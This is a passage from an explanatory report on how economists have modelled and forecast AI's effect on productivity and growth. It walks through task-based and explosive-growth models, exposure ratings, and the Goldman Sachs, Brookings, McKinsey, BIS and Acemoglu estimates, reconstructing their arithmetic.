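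Tracking firms by the year they adopted AI would be a more direct test. If generative AI follows the seven-year pattern of computers, firms that adopted it in 2023 and 2024 should be clearly more productive than similar firms by about 2031. The comparison has to include adopters that closed or gave up on AI, and the deadline has to stay fixed when better models appear, or each new generation of AI could postpone it. If adopters still had no advantage by that deadline, false hopes would better explain the lack of gains from the tools of 2023 and 2024.

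A lasting rise in measured growth would be evidence against Gordon's view, especially if the rise were largest where firms use AI most. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) reports that output per worker in the information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data centers, rose 13.7 percent in the year to mid-2026, compared with 2.2 percent in the whole economy. But the sector employs only 1.8 percent of workers, and its productivity has grown quickly since at least 2010.

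### The lag as a number in forecasts

To use a lag in a forecast, an economist has to choose when AI's gains begin and how long they take to arrive. The driverless vehicle calculation assumes that the gains begin immediately and arrive over ten years, so a total gain of 1.7 percent adds 0.17 percentage points a year. Spread over 20 years, the same gain would add half as much each year.

Forecasters can choose from a wide range of phase-in periods based on past technologies. If AI eventually raises output by 10 percent, a phase-in of seven years, as with firms' computers, adds 1.4 percentage points to annual growth. A phase-in of 30 years, as with factory electricity, adds 0.3. Two forecasters who agree on what AI can do may therefore differ more than fourfold on how much it adds to annual growth. Forecasters can also postpone the gains without reducing them, as some did in 2024 and 2025.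 Those predicting official GDP rather than true output should also subtract the early dip, which is 2 percent in the first year in the invented economy above.

In 2026 economists still saw small effects from AI but expected large ones later. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI has so far had little effect on national productivity and that the recent pickup mostly predates generative AI. They still think large and persistent effects are likely.

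Furman uses the J-curve to explain why the average gain looks modest. Feng reports that Furman divides firms into three groups. Some have hired many people to work out how to use AI, so their hours have risen but their output has not. Most have not yet used it widely. Perhaps 10 percent have learned to use it well and have gained a lot. If firms producing a tenth of output became 10 percent more productive while firms producing another tenth became 5 percent less productive, the national gain would be only 0.5 percent. Furman expects the struggling firms to learn and the others to follow, even if AI models stop improving.

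Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Feng that TFP did not drive the labor productivity gains of 2024 and 2025. He calculated that TFP was falling in 2026, meaning that the same equipment and workers were producing less. Furman forecasts that labor productivity growth will rise from 1.5 to about 2.5 percent a year, far below the 10 percent that some in Silicon Valley hope for. He thinks AI may have added about 0.5 percentage points in total since 2019, or less than 0.1 a year, so most of any lasting boost would still have to come.

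## Automation in growth theory before ChatGPT

To estimate the size of AI's economic payoff, many later forecasters drew on growth models from before ChatGPT, in which machines take over production one task at a time. Depending on the assumptions, these models can produce a one-time gain or growth that speeds up without limit.

### The task-based model

Joseph Zeira published an early version in 1998. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, restate it as an economy in which output requires many tasks. Machines do a share a of them and people do the rest. Capital then earns the share a of national income. Dividing by labor's share, as in the conversion from TFP to labor productivity, gives the long-run growth rate:

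growth of output per person = growth of technology / (1 − a)

Automation raises growth because firms can use output to make more machines but not more workers. If technology improves 1 percent a year, output per person grows 1.5 percent a year when machines do a third of the tasks and 2 percent when they do half.

Automation has spread since the Industrial Revolution, so under this model both growth and capital's share of income should have kept rising. But in the United States, both were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century.

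Acemoglu and Restrepo, whose study of robots found job losses in American commuting zones, published a model in 2018 in which automation has two opposing effects on workers. It displaces them from a task, which lowers labor's share of income. But it also makes production cheaper, which raises incomes and therefore demand for the tasks that people still do. The two effects can differ in size. If a machine does for $95 what a worker did for $100, the worker loses the whole task and the economy gains only $5. If the machine costs $20, the same displacement brings a gain of $80.

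In the model, researchers can also invent new tasks, in which people at first have an advantage over machines. If new tasks appear as fast as machines take over old ones, the share of tasks that are automated stays constant, and so do growth and labor's share of income. This fits the historical record, but the balance isn't guaranteed to last. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, pointed out that if superintelligent machines took over automating tasks, automation could outpace the invention of new tasks.

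### Bottleneck tasks

Aghion and colleagues explained the stable growth differently, using the elasticity of substitution between tasks. This measures how easily the economy can replace one task's output with more of another's. When it is below 1, tasks are poor substitutes. In a hospital, for example, even free and instant laboratory results do little to make up for a shortage of nurses.

Suppose an economy has 100 workers, 100 equally important tasks and no machines, with one worker on each task. Software then makes half of the tasks free. If the elasticity is 0, the economy needs all tasks in fixed proportions. The 50 displaced workers join the other 50, so each remaining task gets two workers and output doubles. If the elasticity is 0.5, output doubles a second time, because an unlimited supply of the free tasks partly makes up for the scarcity of the others. In general, if a share s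 of tasks becomes free and the elasticity is e:

new output / old output = (1 − s)^(−1/(1 − e))

To derive this, let x be the amount of each task and let output be the average of x^r across tasks, raised to the power 1/r, where r = (e − 1)/e. When e is below 1, r is negative, so a task in unlimited supply contributes zero to the average. Each remaining task gets 1/(1 − s) times as much labor as before. With s and e both 0.5, r is −1, x is 2 for the remaining half, and the average is 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.25. Raising that to the power −1 gives an output of 4.

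| Share of tasks that becomes free | Elasticity 0 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1.11 | 1.23 | 1.69 |
| 50 percent | 2 | 4 | 32 |
| 90 percent | 10 | 100 | 100,000 |

The gain in output from automation stays finite as long as people have to do some of the tasks, but it can still be enormous. A fourfold rise in output, for example, means growth of about 15 percent a year if it takes ten years and 2.8 percent a year if it takes 50. In either case it is a level effect, meaning that automation raises output without permanently raising its growth rate.

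The formula overstates the gains because it assumes that AI costs nothing to run and that displaced workers find new tasks at once. For small savings on a few tasks, forecasters can use a simpler approximation, Hulten's theorem. The formula's result also depends heavily on an elasticity whose value is uncertain. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, which goes back to an estimate across three broad groups of occupations, and they note that other estimates range from below 1 to above it. At an elasticity of 1 or more, making even a few tasks free would remove any limit on output.

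Bottlenecks can also make continuous automation produce steady growth. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, output in the labor-only economy grows about 2 percent a year. After a century, machines do 63 percent of the original tasks, but the growth rate is unchanged. Growth of 30 percent a year would require machines to take over about 12 percent of the remaining tasks every year.

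In a simulation by Aghion and colleagues, labor keeps about two thirds of income even as the automated share of tasks approaches 100 percent. Automated goods become so cheap that people spend most of their money on what machines can't do. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Farming similarly became far more productive while shrinking as a share of the economy. Two centuries of automation without runaway growth are therefore what the model would predict, but they provide little evidence about what would happen if AI took over tasks much faster, or all of them.

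### When automated research makes growth explode

So far automation has applied only to making goods and services. If machines also do research, they can improve the technology that makes them productive. How far this goes depends partly on whether ideas are getting harder to find. Charles Jones, one of the authors of the 2017 paper, had modeled this in 1995 with an equation of roughly this form:

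growth of technology = research effort / technology^(1 − φ)

The parameter φ describes how past discoveries affect new ones. If φ is −1, then each time technology doubles, researchers must put in four times the effort to keep it growing at the same rate. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) cites evidence for this pattern from a period of about 80 years, when the number of researchers grew exponentially but income per person in the leading economies grew at a constant rate. Work by Nicholas Bloom and co-authors also supports it. This pattern implies that growth will slow as populations, and with them the number of researchers, stop growing.

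Research gets harder over time partly because human researchers have to learn more and more before they can contribute. AI might escape this problem, since it may be able to absorb far more of what is known. But Aghion and colleagues argued that if researchers have already made the easy discoveries, AI will face the same shortage of them.

They distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises forever but is finite at every date. Fully automating goods production can cause one. Suppose each unit of capital produces 0.4 units of output a year, people invest a quarter of output, and 5 percent of capital wears out annually. Capital then grows by 5 percent a year. If technology improves by 2 percent a year, output grows by 7 percent. Once technology has doubled, capital grows by 15 percent a year and output by 17 percent.

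In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date. Suppose machines do all research, research effort rises in proportion to technology, φ is 0.5, and technology initially grows 2 percent a year. Its growth rate reaches 4 percent after 50 years, 8 percent after another 25 and 16 percent after another 12.5. Because each doubling takes half as long as the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 100 years. No real economy could reach infinite output, but the model may still describe the early part of the path.

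If φ is negative, automating research alone doesn't cause an explosion in this model. Automating goods production as well can change that, because better technology then yields more machines, which do more research. When the elasticity between tasks is exactly 1, and a 1 percent improvement in technology raises output by 1 percent, growth explodes if:

b / ((1 − a) × (1 − φ)) > 1

Here a is the automated share of goods production and b the automated share of research. With φ at −1 and both shares at one third, the left side is 0.25, and growth does not explode. With both shares at two thirds, it reaches 1, the threshold for an explosion, and at 80 percent it is 2. (Philip Trammell found and corrected an error in the original proof.) So growth can explode without full automation even if ideas get harder to find. But if the elasticity is below 1, an explosion requires machines to do every task,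 because any remaining human work would be scarce and hold back the rest.

Even full automation might not accelerate economic growth if some essential process can't improve much. Computing speed has risen about 100 billionfold since the Second World War without making the whole economy accelerate. Power plants, meanwhile, have made only modest gains in efficiency and face limits set by thermodynamics. Growth could also be held back if each invention becomes obsolete almost immediately, because firms then earn nothing from paying human researchers, and any innovation that still needs those researchers slows down.

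### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate at Yale, searched American data for early signs of explosive economic growth. The key parameter in his model is the elasticity of substitution between information capital, such as computers and software, and other inputs, mainly labor. If it is above 1, firms shift toward the input that is improving fastest, and growth accelerates. If the elasticity is 1.25, the workforce is constant and capital becomes 10 percent more productive each year, growth takes off after about 70 years.

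Nordhaus defined a singularity as growth above 20 percent a year and derived six signs that one was approaching. His data ran to about 2015.

| Sign | Finding |
|---|---|
| Capital substitutes easily for labor | Unclear, elasticity close to 1 |
| Productivity growth rises | No |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes, but about a century from the threshold |
| Capital grows faster than output | No |
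| Information capital's share of all capital rises | Yes, but more than a century from the threshold |
| Industries outside IT show gains that IT statistics miss | No |

He also checked whether consumers were shifting their spending toward the goods whose prices fell fastest. He found that they were shifting it slightly away from those goods, which slowed consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

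The tests are better at detecting an explosion that has begun than at giving decades of warning. The two dates come from extending slow trends in a straight line, but the theory describes accelerating trends. Capital's share can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI, such as housing costs. *Data-Driven Automation* challenges the theory behind the first test. In that 2026 model, growth can become unbounded even when tasks are poor substitutes, because machines keep improving as data accumulate.

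The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) updates the exercise monthly with 12 indicators. In July 2026 it rated two as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six, including growth in output and productivity, as neutral, and found "no decisive evidence" overall. The two strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, were continuing long-running upward trends. Such trends can count as strong evidence because the lab compares recent values with a flat line from 2010. The lab dropped the test of whether capital grows faster than output because a unit of capital should eventually produce more, not less, in an automated economy.

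### Hanson's machines and the survey of conditions

In 2001, Robin Hanson, whose work Accenture adapted for its 2016 forecast, modeled machines that can do all human work. His model implies that rapid growth could begin without a sudden advance in AI. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) presents a version in which such machines already exist but are too expensive to replace workers. As the economy accumulates ordinary equipment, wages rise until it becomes cheaper to use the machines.

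If equipment earns a third of income, firms start building these machines when capital per worker exceeds half the price of a machine. At a price of $1 million, the threshold is $500,000. If capital per worker started at $250,000 and grew 2 percent a year, it would reach that threshold in 35 years. If the price fell to $500,000, the threshold would fall to $250,000, which the economy would already have reached.

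Hanson also considered land and other resources that people can't produce. If their share of income stays at 5 percent and machines can replace all labor, long-run growth is 1/0.05, or 20, times the rate of technological progress, so progress of 1 percent a year would produce growth of 20 percent. Without automation, with capital earning a third of income and population constant, the same progress would produce growth of 1.5 percent. If the resource share were 10 percent, growth with full automation would be only 10 percent, and if the share keeps rising as resources become scarce, growth eventually slows much further.

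Trammell and Korinek reviewed this literature in a survey that was circulating in draft by 2021. They conclude that fully automating production would greatly raise growth under almost any standard assumptions, even without automated research, but that automating research alone might not. Labor's share of income would fall toward zero. Wages could also fall, but they could rise if a tiny share of a vastly larger economy were more than workers earn now. They give no probabilities for these outcomes.

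### The explosive-growth argument

Davidson estimated the probability of explosive growth by 2100 in a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization now called Coefficient Giving. He defined explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30 percent a year, which would double the economy in under three years. His argument for expecting it has roughly five premises, each of which has drawn an objection.

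1. *Before about 1880, growth accelerated because more output supported more people, who produced more ideas.* World output growth first exceeded 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent in 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. But the ancient figures are very uncertain, and most researchers on long-run growth emphasize a single change around the Industrial Revolution.

2. *The acceleration ended because richer families had fewer children.* More output then no longer meant more researchers. The slowdown might instead have come from ideas getting harder to find. Davidson replies that in several growth models a population that kept growing with output would have overcome that difficulty.

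3. *AI will be able to replace people in nearly all production and research.* One essential task that resists automation could hold back the rest, and people may insist on a human for some work, such as care. Davidson accepts this as a serious possibility. He answers that firms might reorganize work to avoid the task, and that partial automation could still speed up growth for a time.

4. *Firms can use output to build more AI workers, which restores the old feedback loop.* Critics object that research has diminishing returns. The mathematics favors Davidson here, since a large enough automated share of production and research can outweigh even steeply diminishing returns. This reply assumes that premise 3 is true.

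5. *Nothing else will stop growth before it reaches 30 percent.* Regulation, mining, slow physical experiments and people's ability to adjust could all do so. Davidson notes that China averaged 9.5 percent growth from 1979 to 2018 and that people already run businesses growing 30 percent a year. Neither example shows that the whole world economy could grow that fast.

The first two premises make explosive growth look like a return to an old pattern, but the argument can hold without them, because modern growth models also produce much faster growth if machines can replace labor. The third and fifth premises matter more, and neither follows from growth theory. Davidson puts the chance that some bottleneck prevents 30 percent growth below one half, but says he spent very little time on that question.

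He gives a probability of more than 30 percent that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time, and more than one third that it then causes explosive growth. Multiplying the two gives more than 10 percent. In an appendix, he gives an overall estimate of about 30 percent. He also finds stagnation plausible if such AI doesn't arrive, because population growth is slowing.

Economists in a survey he cites were far more cautious. All of them thought it 90 percent likely that growth in output per person would average less than 5 percent a year through 2100. They had seen data only for the twentieth century, and the survey did not ask them about advanced AI. The dispute continued after 2022. For instance, Potlogea and Ho (2025) reported in *AI and explosive growth redux* that bottlenecks slowed growth in their simulations less than they had expected.

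### Why the models gave no ten-year forecasts

Growth theorists mostly worked out where an economy ends up under given conditions. According to an early summary, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* surveyed long-run effects rather than the transition. An economist can show that full automation leads to 20 percent growth without knowing whether full automation will take 15 years or 150 years.

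The models need the pace of automation as an input. Aghion and colleagues considered modeling it as a result of research effort but judged that economists didn't know enough to choose the right assumptions, so they tried several paths. The choice of path largely determines a ten-year forecast, just as the phase-in period does in forecasts based on earlier technologies.

Historical data couldn't settle the question either. Nordhaus estimated the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor but could not reliably distinguish it from 1, the value that separates eventual stagnation from explosive growth in his model. A small error around that value completely changes the result over a century. It may matter less over ten years than how many firms use AI and how much they save on each task, which the growth models did not specify.

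Korinek and colleagues later turned the task-based model into three scenarios for 2030 by supplying those missing inputs. They assume a path for the share of tasks AI affects, how widely firms use it, the gain on each task, how often it replaces workers and how many new tasks appear. They also leave out some of the feedback between research and automation, so their model can't produce explosive growth. In all three scenarios, faster research raises labor productivity by well under 1 percent by 2030.

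## Exposure to language models and the high estimates of 2023

The growth models left open how much work AI could take over within ten years. After ChatGPT came out, researchers tried to estimate this directly by going through lists of workers' tasks and judging which ones a language model could speed up. Their measure, called exposure, is the share of work that AI could do or make much faster, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Between March and June 2023, Goldman Sachs, three economists writing for the Brookings Institution, and McKinsey all used such judgments to estimate growth. Some of their figures were well above one percentage point a year.

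### How the raters measured exposure

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) rated how exposed work tasks are to language models, and several later forecasters used its ratings. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. They started from O\*NET, a database that divides American occupations into 19,265 tasks. A task counts as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time a person needs for it without lowering the quality. Quality counts as equal if the recipient would not notice or care that AI had helped.

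The raters separated tasks that ChatGPT alone could speed up this much from tasks that would also need other software, which might not exist yet. The share of exposed tasks depends heavily on how one counts the second group.

| Tasks counted as exposed | Human raters | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Only those that ChatGPT alone could speed up | 15 percent | 14 percent |
| Also those needing more software, at half weight | 31 percent | 35 percent |
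| Also those needing more software, at full weight | 47 percent | 56 percent |

Eloundou and her co-authors rated many of the activities themselves, including those that clearly required physical work. Contractors who had reviewed the output of earlier OpenAI models rated the rest. An early version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, separately rated every task. The human raters knew language models well but came from a narrow range of occupations. They mostly did not know which occupation an activity belonged to.

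For the narrowest measure, people and GPT-4 gave the same answer 81 percent of the time. But both rated about 85 percent of tasks as not exposed, so they would have agreed on about 75 percent even if they had picked the exposed tasks at random. The correlation between their ratings was only 0.22. They therefore agreed much more closely on the share of tasks that were exposed, 15 and 14 percent, than on which tasks those were. For the broadest measure, the correlation was higher, at 0.65.

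On the middle measure, about 80 percent of American workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 percent were in occupations with more than half exposed. Translators, writers and public relations specialists were among the most exposed. Better-paid occupations were generally more exposed and occupations open to robots generally less, which is another reason data on robots were a poor guide to language models.

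### What exposure leaves out

Eloundou and colleagues did not predict when firms would adopt the technology, and their ratings did not distinguish between helping a worker and replacing one. They considered their 50 percent threshold somewhat arbitrary and guessed that real time savings would be smaller than the raters thought.

Even with full adoption, the estimated productivity gain depends heavily on how exposure is measured. Suppose all tasks take equal time and AI halves the time for each exposed task. If 15 percent of tasks are exposed, workers save 7.5 percent of their hours and output per hour rises 8 percent. If 47 percent are exposed, they save 23.5 percent and output per hour rises 31 percent.

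A task can also be exposed without being worth any money to an AI company. One of O\*NET's tasks for online merchants is to e-mail customers to confirm their purchase and its shipment. ChatGPT could write that message in far less than half the time a person would need, so the task fits the definition. But online shops already send these messages automatically with ordinary software, at almost no cost, so no merchant would pay for a language model to do it. If a merchant has 20 equally important tasks, this one adds five percentage points to the merchant's exposure but doesn't raise productivity. Eloundou and colleagues noticed that people and GPT-4 tended to have trouble classifying tasks that existing technology can automate, such as making reservations.

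To get from exposure to a productivity gain, a forecaster needs two more numbers:

productivity gain ≈ exposed share of work × share of that work for which firms use AI × saving where they use it

The second number is zero for the confirmation e-mail, and also when AI can do a task but costs more than the worker. Daron Acemoglu later started from the same ratings but chose modest values for both numbers, so his estimate was far lower than those of 2023.

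### From exposure to growth at Goldman Sachs

On March 26, 2023, Goldman Sachs published *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, by Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues. They estimated that generative AI could raise American labor productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years, doubling its recent pace, and could eventually raise world GDP by 7 percent.

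For their own estimate of exposure, the bank's economists judged that AI could automate 13 of O\*NET's 39 broad work activities, such as processing information and scheduling. They assumed AI could handle these up to level 4 on O\*NET's seven-point scale of difficulty. Working out the interest cost of financing a new building is a level 4 task, for example, while analyzing the cost of medical care at all American hospitals is level 6. They excluded occupations with a lot of outdoor or physical work. On these assumptions, AI could do a quarter of all work in the United States, including 46 percent of office support work but only 6 percent of construction.

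They then sorted workers by how much of their job was exposed. The 7 percent with at least half of their work exposed would lose their jobs to AI. The 63 percent with between 10 and 49 percent exposed would keep their jobs and become more productive. The remaining 30 percent would see no effect. The report's much-quoted figure of 300 million full-time jobs worldwide measures the amount of exposed work, not expected job losses.

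Hatzius and colleagues based their productivity estimate for workers who keep their jobs on five studies of firms that had adopted earlier kinds of AI. Productivity at those firms had generally grown two to three percentage points a year faster after adoption. They assumed that displaced workers would mostly find new jobs in which they were only slightly less productive.

These inputs allow a rough reconstruction. The workers who keep their jobs contribute:

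0.63 × 2 to 3 points = 1.3 to 1.9 points a year

AI takes over the displaced workers' old jobs, so their output in new jobs is additional. If they are 10 percent less productive than before, they add 0.07 × 0.9, or 6.3 percent, to total output over ten years, about 0.6 points a year. Adding the contribution from workers who keep their jobs gives a total of between 1.9 and 2.5 points, well above the published 1.5. The total would be 1.5 only if the workers who keep their jobs gained 1.4 points a year, less than in any of the five studies. The stated inputs explain why the estimate is large, but they don't produce the exact figure.

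The reconstruction also shows that the exposure estimate contributes little directly. It determines which group a worker belongs to, but most of the gain comes from the five adoption studies. A worker with 12 percent of their work exposed appears to get the same boost as one with 48 percent. The firms in the adoption studies had chosen to adopt AI, so they may have been improving anyway, and they used an older kind of AI. Hatzius and colleagues acknowledged that the change in technology made the results hard to extrapolate.

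They varied the main assumptions one at a time:

| Assumption | Added growth, points a year |
|---|---|
| AI can do only much easier tasks | 0.3 |
| Gains take 30 years | 0.5 |
| Gains take 20 years | 0.7 |
| No workers lose their jobs | about 1.2 |
| Main estimate | 1.5 |
| Many more workers lose their jobs | 2.4 |
| AI can do much harder tasks | 2.9 |

The assumption about how difficult a task AI can do matters most, and it was the one for which the bank's economists had the least evidence in early 2023. The more workers AI displaces, the faster productivity grows. Total output also grows faster, but only if those workers find new jobs, as Hatzius and colleagues assumed they would.

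The ten years begin when about half of businesses have adopted generative AI, not in 2023. With the electric motor and the personal computer, productivity growth picked up at about that level of adoption, roughly 20 years after the invention. Annual growth then rose by about 1.5 percentage points, the same as the bank's estimate for AI.

The figure of 7 percent for world GDP is harder to explain. Hatzius and colleagues put the worldwide boost to productivity growth at 1.4 points a year for ten years, which compounds to about 15 percent, about twice the GDP figure. The bank expected the gains to come later in emerging economies, which would lower the world total, but its report doesn't show how 1.4 points a year becomes 7 percent.

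Goldman Sachs kept all of this out of its baseline forecasts because the capabilities of AI and the timing of its adoption were too uncertain. When the bank did include AI, in *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*, it forecast that AI would add only 0.4 percentage points to American growth by 2034. Its economists still thought AI could automate about a quarter of work. The two growth figures cover different periods, so the lower one is not strictly a revision, but it shows how much a forecast can fall when forecasters have to specify when the growth will occur.

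### The Brookings estimate and the early workplace trials

*Machines of mind* (Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, May 2023) used a simpler calculation. If AI makes people who work with words, numbers and ideas 30 percent more productive, and their work accounts for 60 percent of the economy, total output rises by 18 percent (0.3 × 0.6). Axios' *What AI means for growth, incomes and inflation* (2023) calculated that this equals 1.7 percentage points of growth a year over ten years.

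The 60 percent is the share of cognitive work in the economy, so this calculation assumes that all such work is exposed and that all of it eventually benefits. The 30 percent is an illustration. To show that large gains were plausible, the three economists cited the few studies then available:

- In a 2022 study by Kalliamvakou, programmers wrote code up to twice as fast with a tool based on GPT-3.
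- Noy and Zhang found in 2023 that people could complete many writing tasks twice as fast with AI.
- Korinek estimated from 25 uses of language models that economists could become 10 to 20 percent more productive.
- Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that call center workers became 14 percent more productive with an AI assistant, and the least experienced more than 30 percent.

Only the call center study measured ordinary work in a real company, and its average gain was less than half of the 30 percent in the calculation. Speed on a single task also overstates the gain for a whole job. If AI doubles the coding speed of a programmer who spends 40 percent of the week writing code, the programmer saves 20 percent of the week and can produce 25 percent more. The trials tested chatbots and coding assistants from 2022 and early 2023, so they could show little about later systems. *Economic impact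 of AI in emerging market economies* (Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a wider group of studies, including the writing and call center trials, generally found gains of between 10 and 65 percent. In programming, junior developers gained 21 to 67 percent and senior developers 7 to 26 percent.

The timing of the 18 percent gain was uncertain too. In their first version, published on May 5, Baily and colleagues gave no period for the 30 percent improvement. Five days later they added that it would take "a decade or two," but their chart still used ten years. Over two decades, an 18 percent gain comes to about 0.8 percentage points a year.

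They expected a second and eventually larger gain from faster innovation, because scientists, engineers and managers would also become more productive. In their most optimistic path, this adds one percentage point to growth every year, on top of the 18 percent. The table reconstructs the paths from their assumptions.

| Path | Productivity gain after 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 percent growth a year without AI | 16 percent | 35 percent |
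| With the one-time gain of 18 percent | 37 percent | 59 percent |
| Also with one extra point of growth a year | 51 percent | 93 percent |

The extra percentage point is larger than their reasoning supports. They suggest that if the people behind innovation become 20 percent more productive, productivity growth rises by 20 percent, from 2 to 2.4 percent a year. By the same rule, a 30 percent improvement would raise growth from 1.5 to 1.95 percent, or 0.45 points. A full point would require those people to become 67 percent more productive.

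Baily and his co-authors also expected this faster growth to last forever. But in a 2026 model by Korinek and others, a one-time increase in research effort doesn't change the long-run growth rate. The evidence for the innovation effect is still only "suggestive," according to Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026).

In their Brookings estimate, Baily and colleagues treated exposure as if it were automation, and reports on the estimate often did the same. Citing Eloundou and her co-authors, they wrote that AI could eventually perform half or more of the tasks of up to 49 percent of the workforce. But the original figure was for tasks that people could do at least twice as fast with AI, possibly while still doing part of the work themselves.

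### McKinsey's two ranges

McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI*, published in June 2023, estimates that generative AI alone would add 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points a year to global productivity growth up to 2040. All automation technologies together, including generative AI, would add 0.5 to 3.4 points. (Another McKinsey summary puts the combined range at 0.2 to 3.3.) Quoting 3.4 points as the effect of generative AI overstates its upper estimate more than fivefold, because other technologies account for 2.8 of those points.

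McKinsey's economists examined more than 2,100 work activities in about 850 occupations. They estimated when technology could perform each activity, then allowed time for companies to develop products, for the products to become cheaper than labor, and for their use to spread. They concluded that existing technology could in theory automate activities that take up 60 to 70 percent of working time. That is more than twice the share Goldman Sachs estimated, partly because it includes technologies other than generative AI. But the lower end of the growth range is small because it reflects slow adoption of those technologies. For both ranges, the economists also assumed that workers whose tasks AI takes over move to other work that is at least as productive as what they did in 2022.

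Over 17 years, an extra 0.1 to 0.6 points of growth a year would raise output per hour by about 2 to 11 percent. Even the upper figure is below the 18 percent that Baily and colleagues expected after ten years.

The 2023 ranges estimate the effect of automating individual work activities, whereas McKinsey's 2018 model simulated the adoption of AI in general, so the ranges are not a revision of that model. McKinsey did revise its 2017 work on automation, raising the share of working time that could be automated from about 50 percent to 60–70 percent, mainly because computers had become much better at understanding language. Its experts had expected technology to match the median person at this in 2027 at the earliest, but the new analysis put the date at 2023. The midpoint of the estimates for when half of today's work would be automated moved from about 2053 to 2045.

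The productivity ranges are less directly comparable. McKinsey's 2017 chart showed a gain of 0.3 to 2.2 percentage points a year for 2015 to 2030, and its 2023 report gave 0.5 to 3.4 for 2023 to 2040. Both cover automation as a whole over a similar length of time, so the increase probably reflects greater optimism, but some of it may come from the later start.

### How one estimate became another's input

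By 2024 other economists were using the high estimates as a starting point. In *The impact of artificial intelligence on output and inflation* (2024), Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, studied how AI would affect prices and industries. They assumed that AI's total effect on productivity would be 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years, which they described as in line with plausible estimates in the literature.

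That literature was small. In their introduction, they cite Goldman Sachs and the Brookings paper for a gain of "around 1 percentage point" a year. *Artificial intelligence, labour markets and inflation*, a July brief by Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues (2024), cites the same two sources for a range of 0.5 to 1.5 points. The model's assumption was at the top of their own range. The two sources were also not fully independent, because Baily and his co-authors had called Goldman Sachs' 7 percent figure reasonable in the Brookings paper.

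In the BIS model, exposure affects only how the assumed gain is divided among industries. Aldasoro and colleagues used an older index by Felten and co-authors, based on a survey about whether ten applications of AI could assist each of 52 workplace abilities. Finance scored highest and agriculture lowest. The index doesn't classify jobs as replaced or assisted, which the BIS economists saw as an advantage because such judgments can determine the result in advance. Goldman Sachs made a judgment of this kind when it set its cutoff at half of a worker's tasks. In the model, an industry's exposure had little connection with how much its output eventually grew. Demand for its products and the cost of its supplies mattered more.

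According to Cunningham, GDP in the model was almost 30 percent higher after ten years than it would have been without AI. Elfsbacka-Schmöller (2024), in *Discussion*, gives the long-run gain as 35 percent. The ten-year gain is much larger than the 16 percent that 1.5 points a year would compound to, probably in large part because Goldman Sachs had estimated labor productivity, while the BIS model applied the 1.5 points to total factor productivity (TFP), and firms in the model then invested more in response. Dividing 1.5 by a labor share of 0.6 gives 2.5 points a year, or 28 percent over a decade. If the original 1.5 points already included some of the gain from additional investment, the model counted that part twice.

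Cunningham's list of forecasts has separate entries for Goldman Sachs, Brookings and the BIS, at 1.5, 2.8 and 2.5 points a year. The BIS figure depends on the other two, so these are not three independent findings that AI will add more than a point to growth. The BIS lowered its input as the literature changed. In 2026 it put the median estimate across studies at about 0.5 points of TFP growth a year. Gambacorta and colleagues used that figure, a third of what BIS economists had assumed two years earlier, for the United States in their simulations.

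## Cost savings per task and the low estimates of 2024

Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could do a quarter of American work, and Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, put the share at a fifth. But the bank forecast that AI would add 1.5 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth, while Acemoglu's forecast comes to about 0.12. The difference in exposed work therefore explains little of the gap. Acemoglu also estimated how much of that work firms could profitably give to AI and how much they would save on it, and both estimates were low.

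### Hulten's theorem

Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, combined these quantities with a version of a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. When a technology makes some tasks cheaper, TFP rises by roughly those tasks' share of the economy times their average cost saving:

TFP gain ≈ s × π

Here s is the affected tasks' share of GDP and π is the fraction by which their cost falls.

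If bookkeeping makes up 3 percent of an economy's costs and software makes it 10 percent cheaper, 0.3 percent of the economy's resources are freed for other uses. In a competitive economy, firms have already moved workers and machines to wherever they earn the most, so an extra hour of work is worth about the same in one use as in another. Output therefore rises by about 0.3 percent wherever the bookkeepers go. The forecaster doesn't need to know the elasticity of substitution, on which the growth models depended heavily. But this shortcut works only for small savings, because a large one changes how much people spend on bookkeeping and therefore its 3 percent share of costs.

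### Acemoglu's estimate, step by step

Acemoglu calculated the exposed share from GPT-4's ratings in the study by Eloundou and colleagues. He averaged them by occupation and weighted each occupation by its share of American wages, which gave 20 percent.

The profitable share comes from a study of computer vision, AI that interprets images. Svanberg and co-authors found that at current costs, American firms would gain from using AI for only 23 percent of the vision tasks it could do. Acemoglu applied that figure to all exposed work for the next ten years. Since he counted 20 percent of tasks as exposed, using AI would be profitable for 4.6 percent of all tasks.

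For the saving, he averaged the gains in two of the early trials, 40 percent for writing and 14 percent for call center work, to get 27 percent. This applies only to labor, which accounts for 53.5 percent of costs in his calculation, so the total cost of an affected task falls by 0.27 × 0.535, or 14.4 percent. Multiplying all four inputs gives the result:

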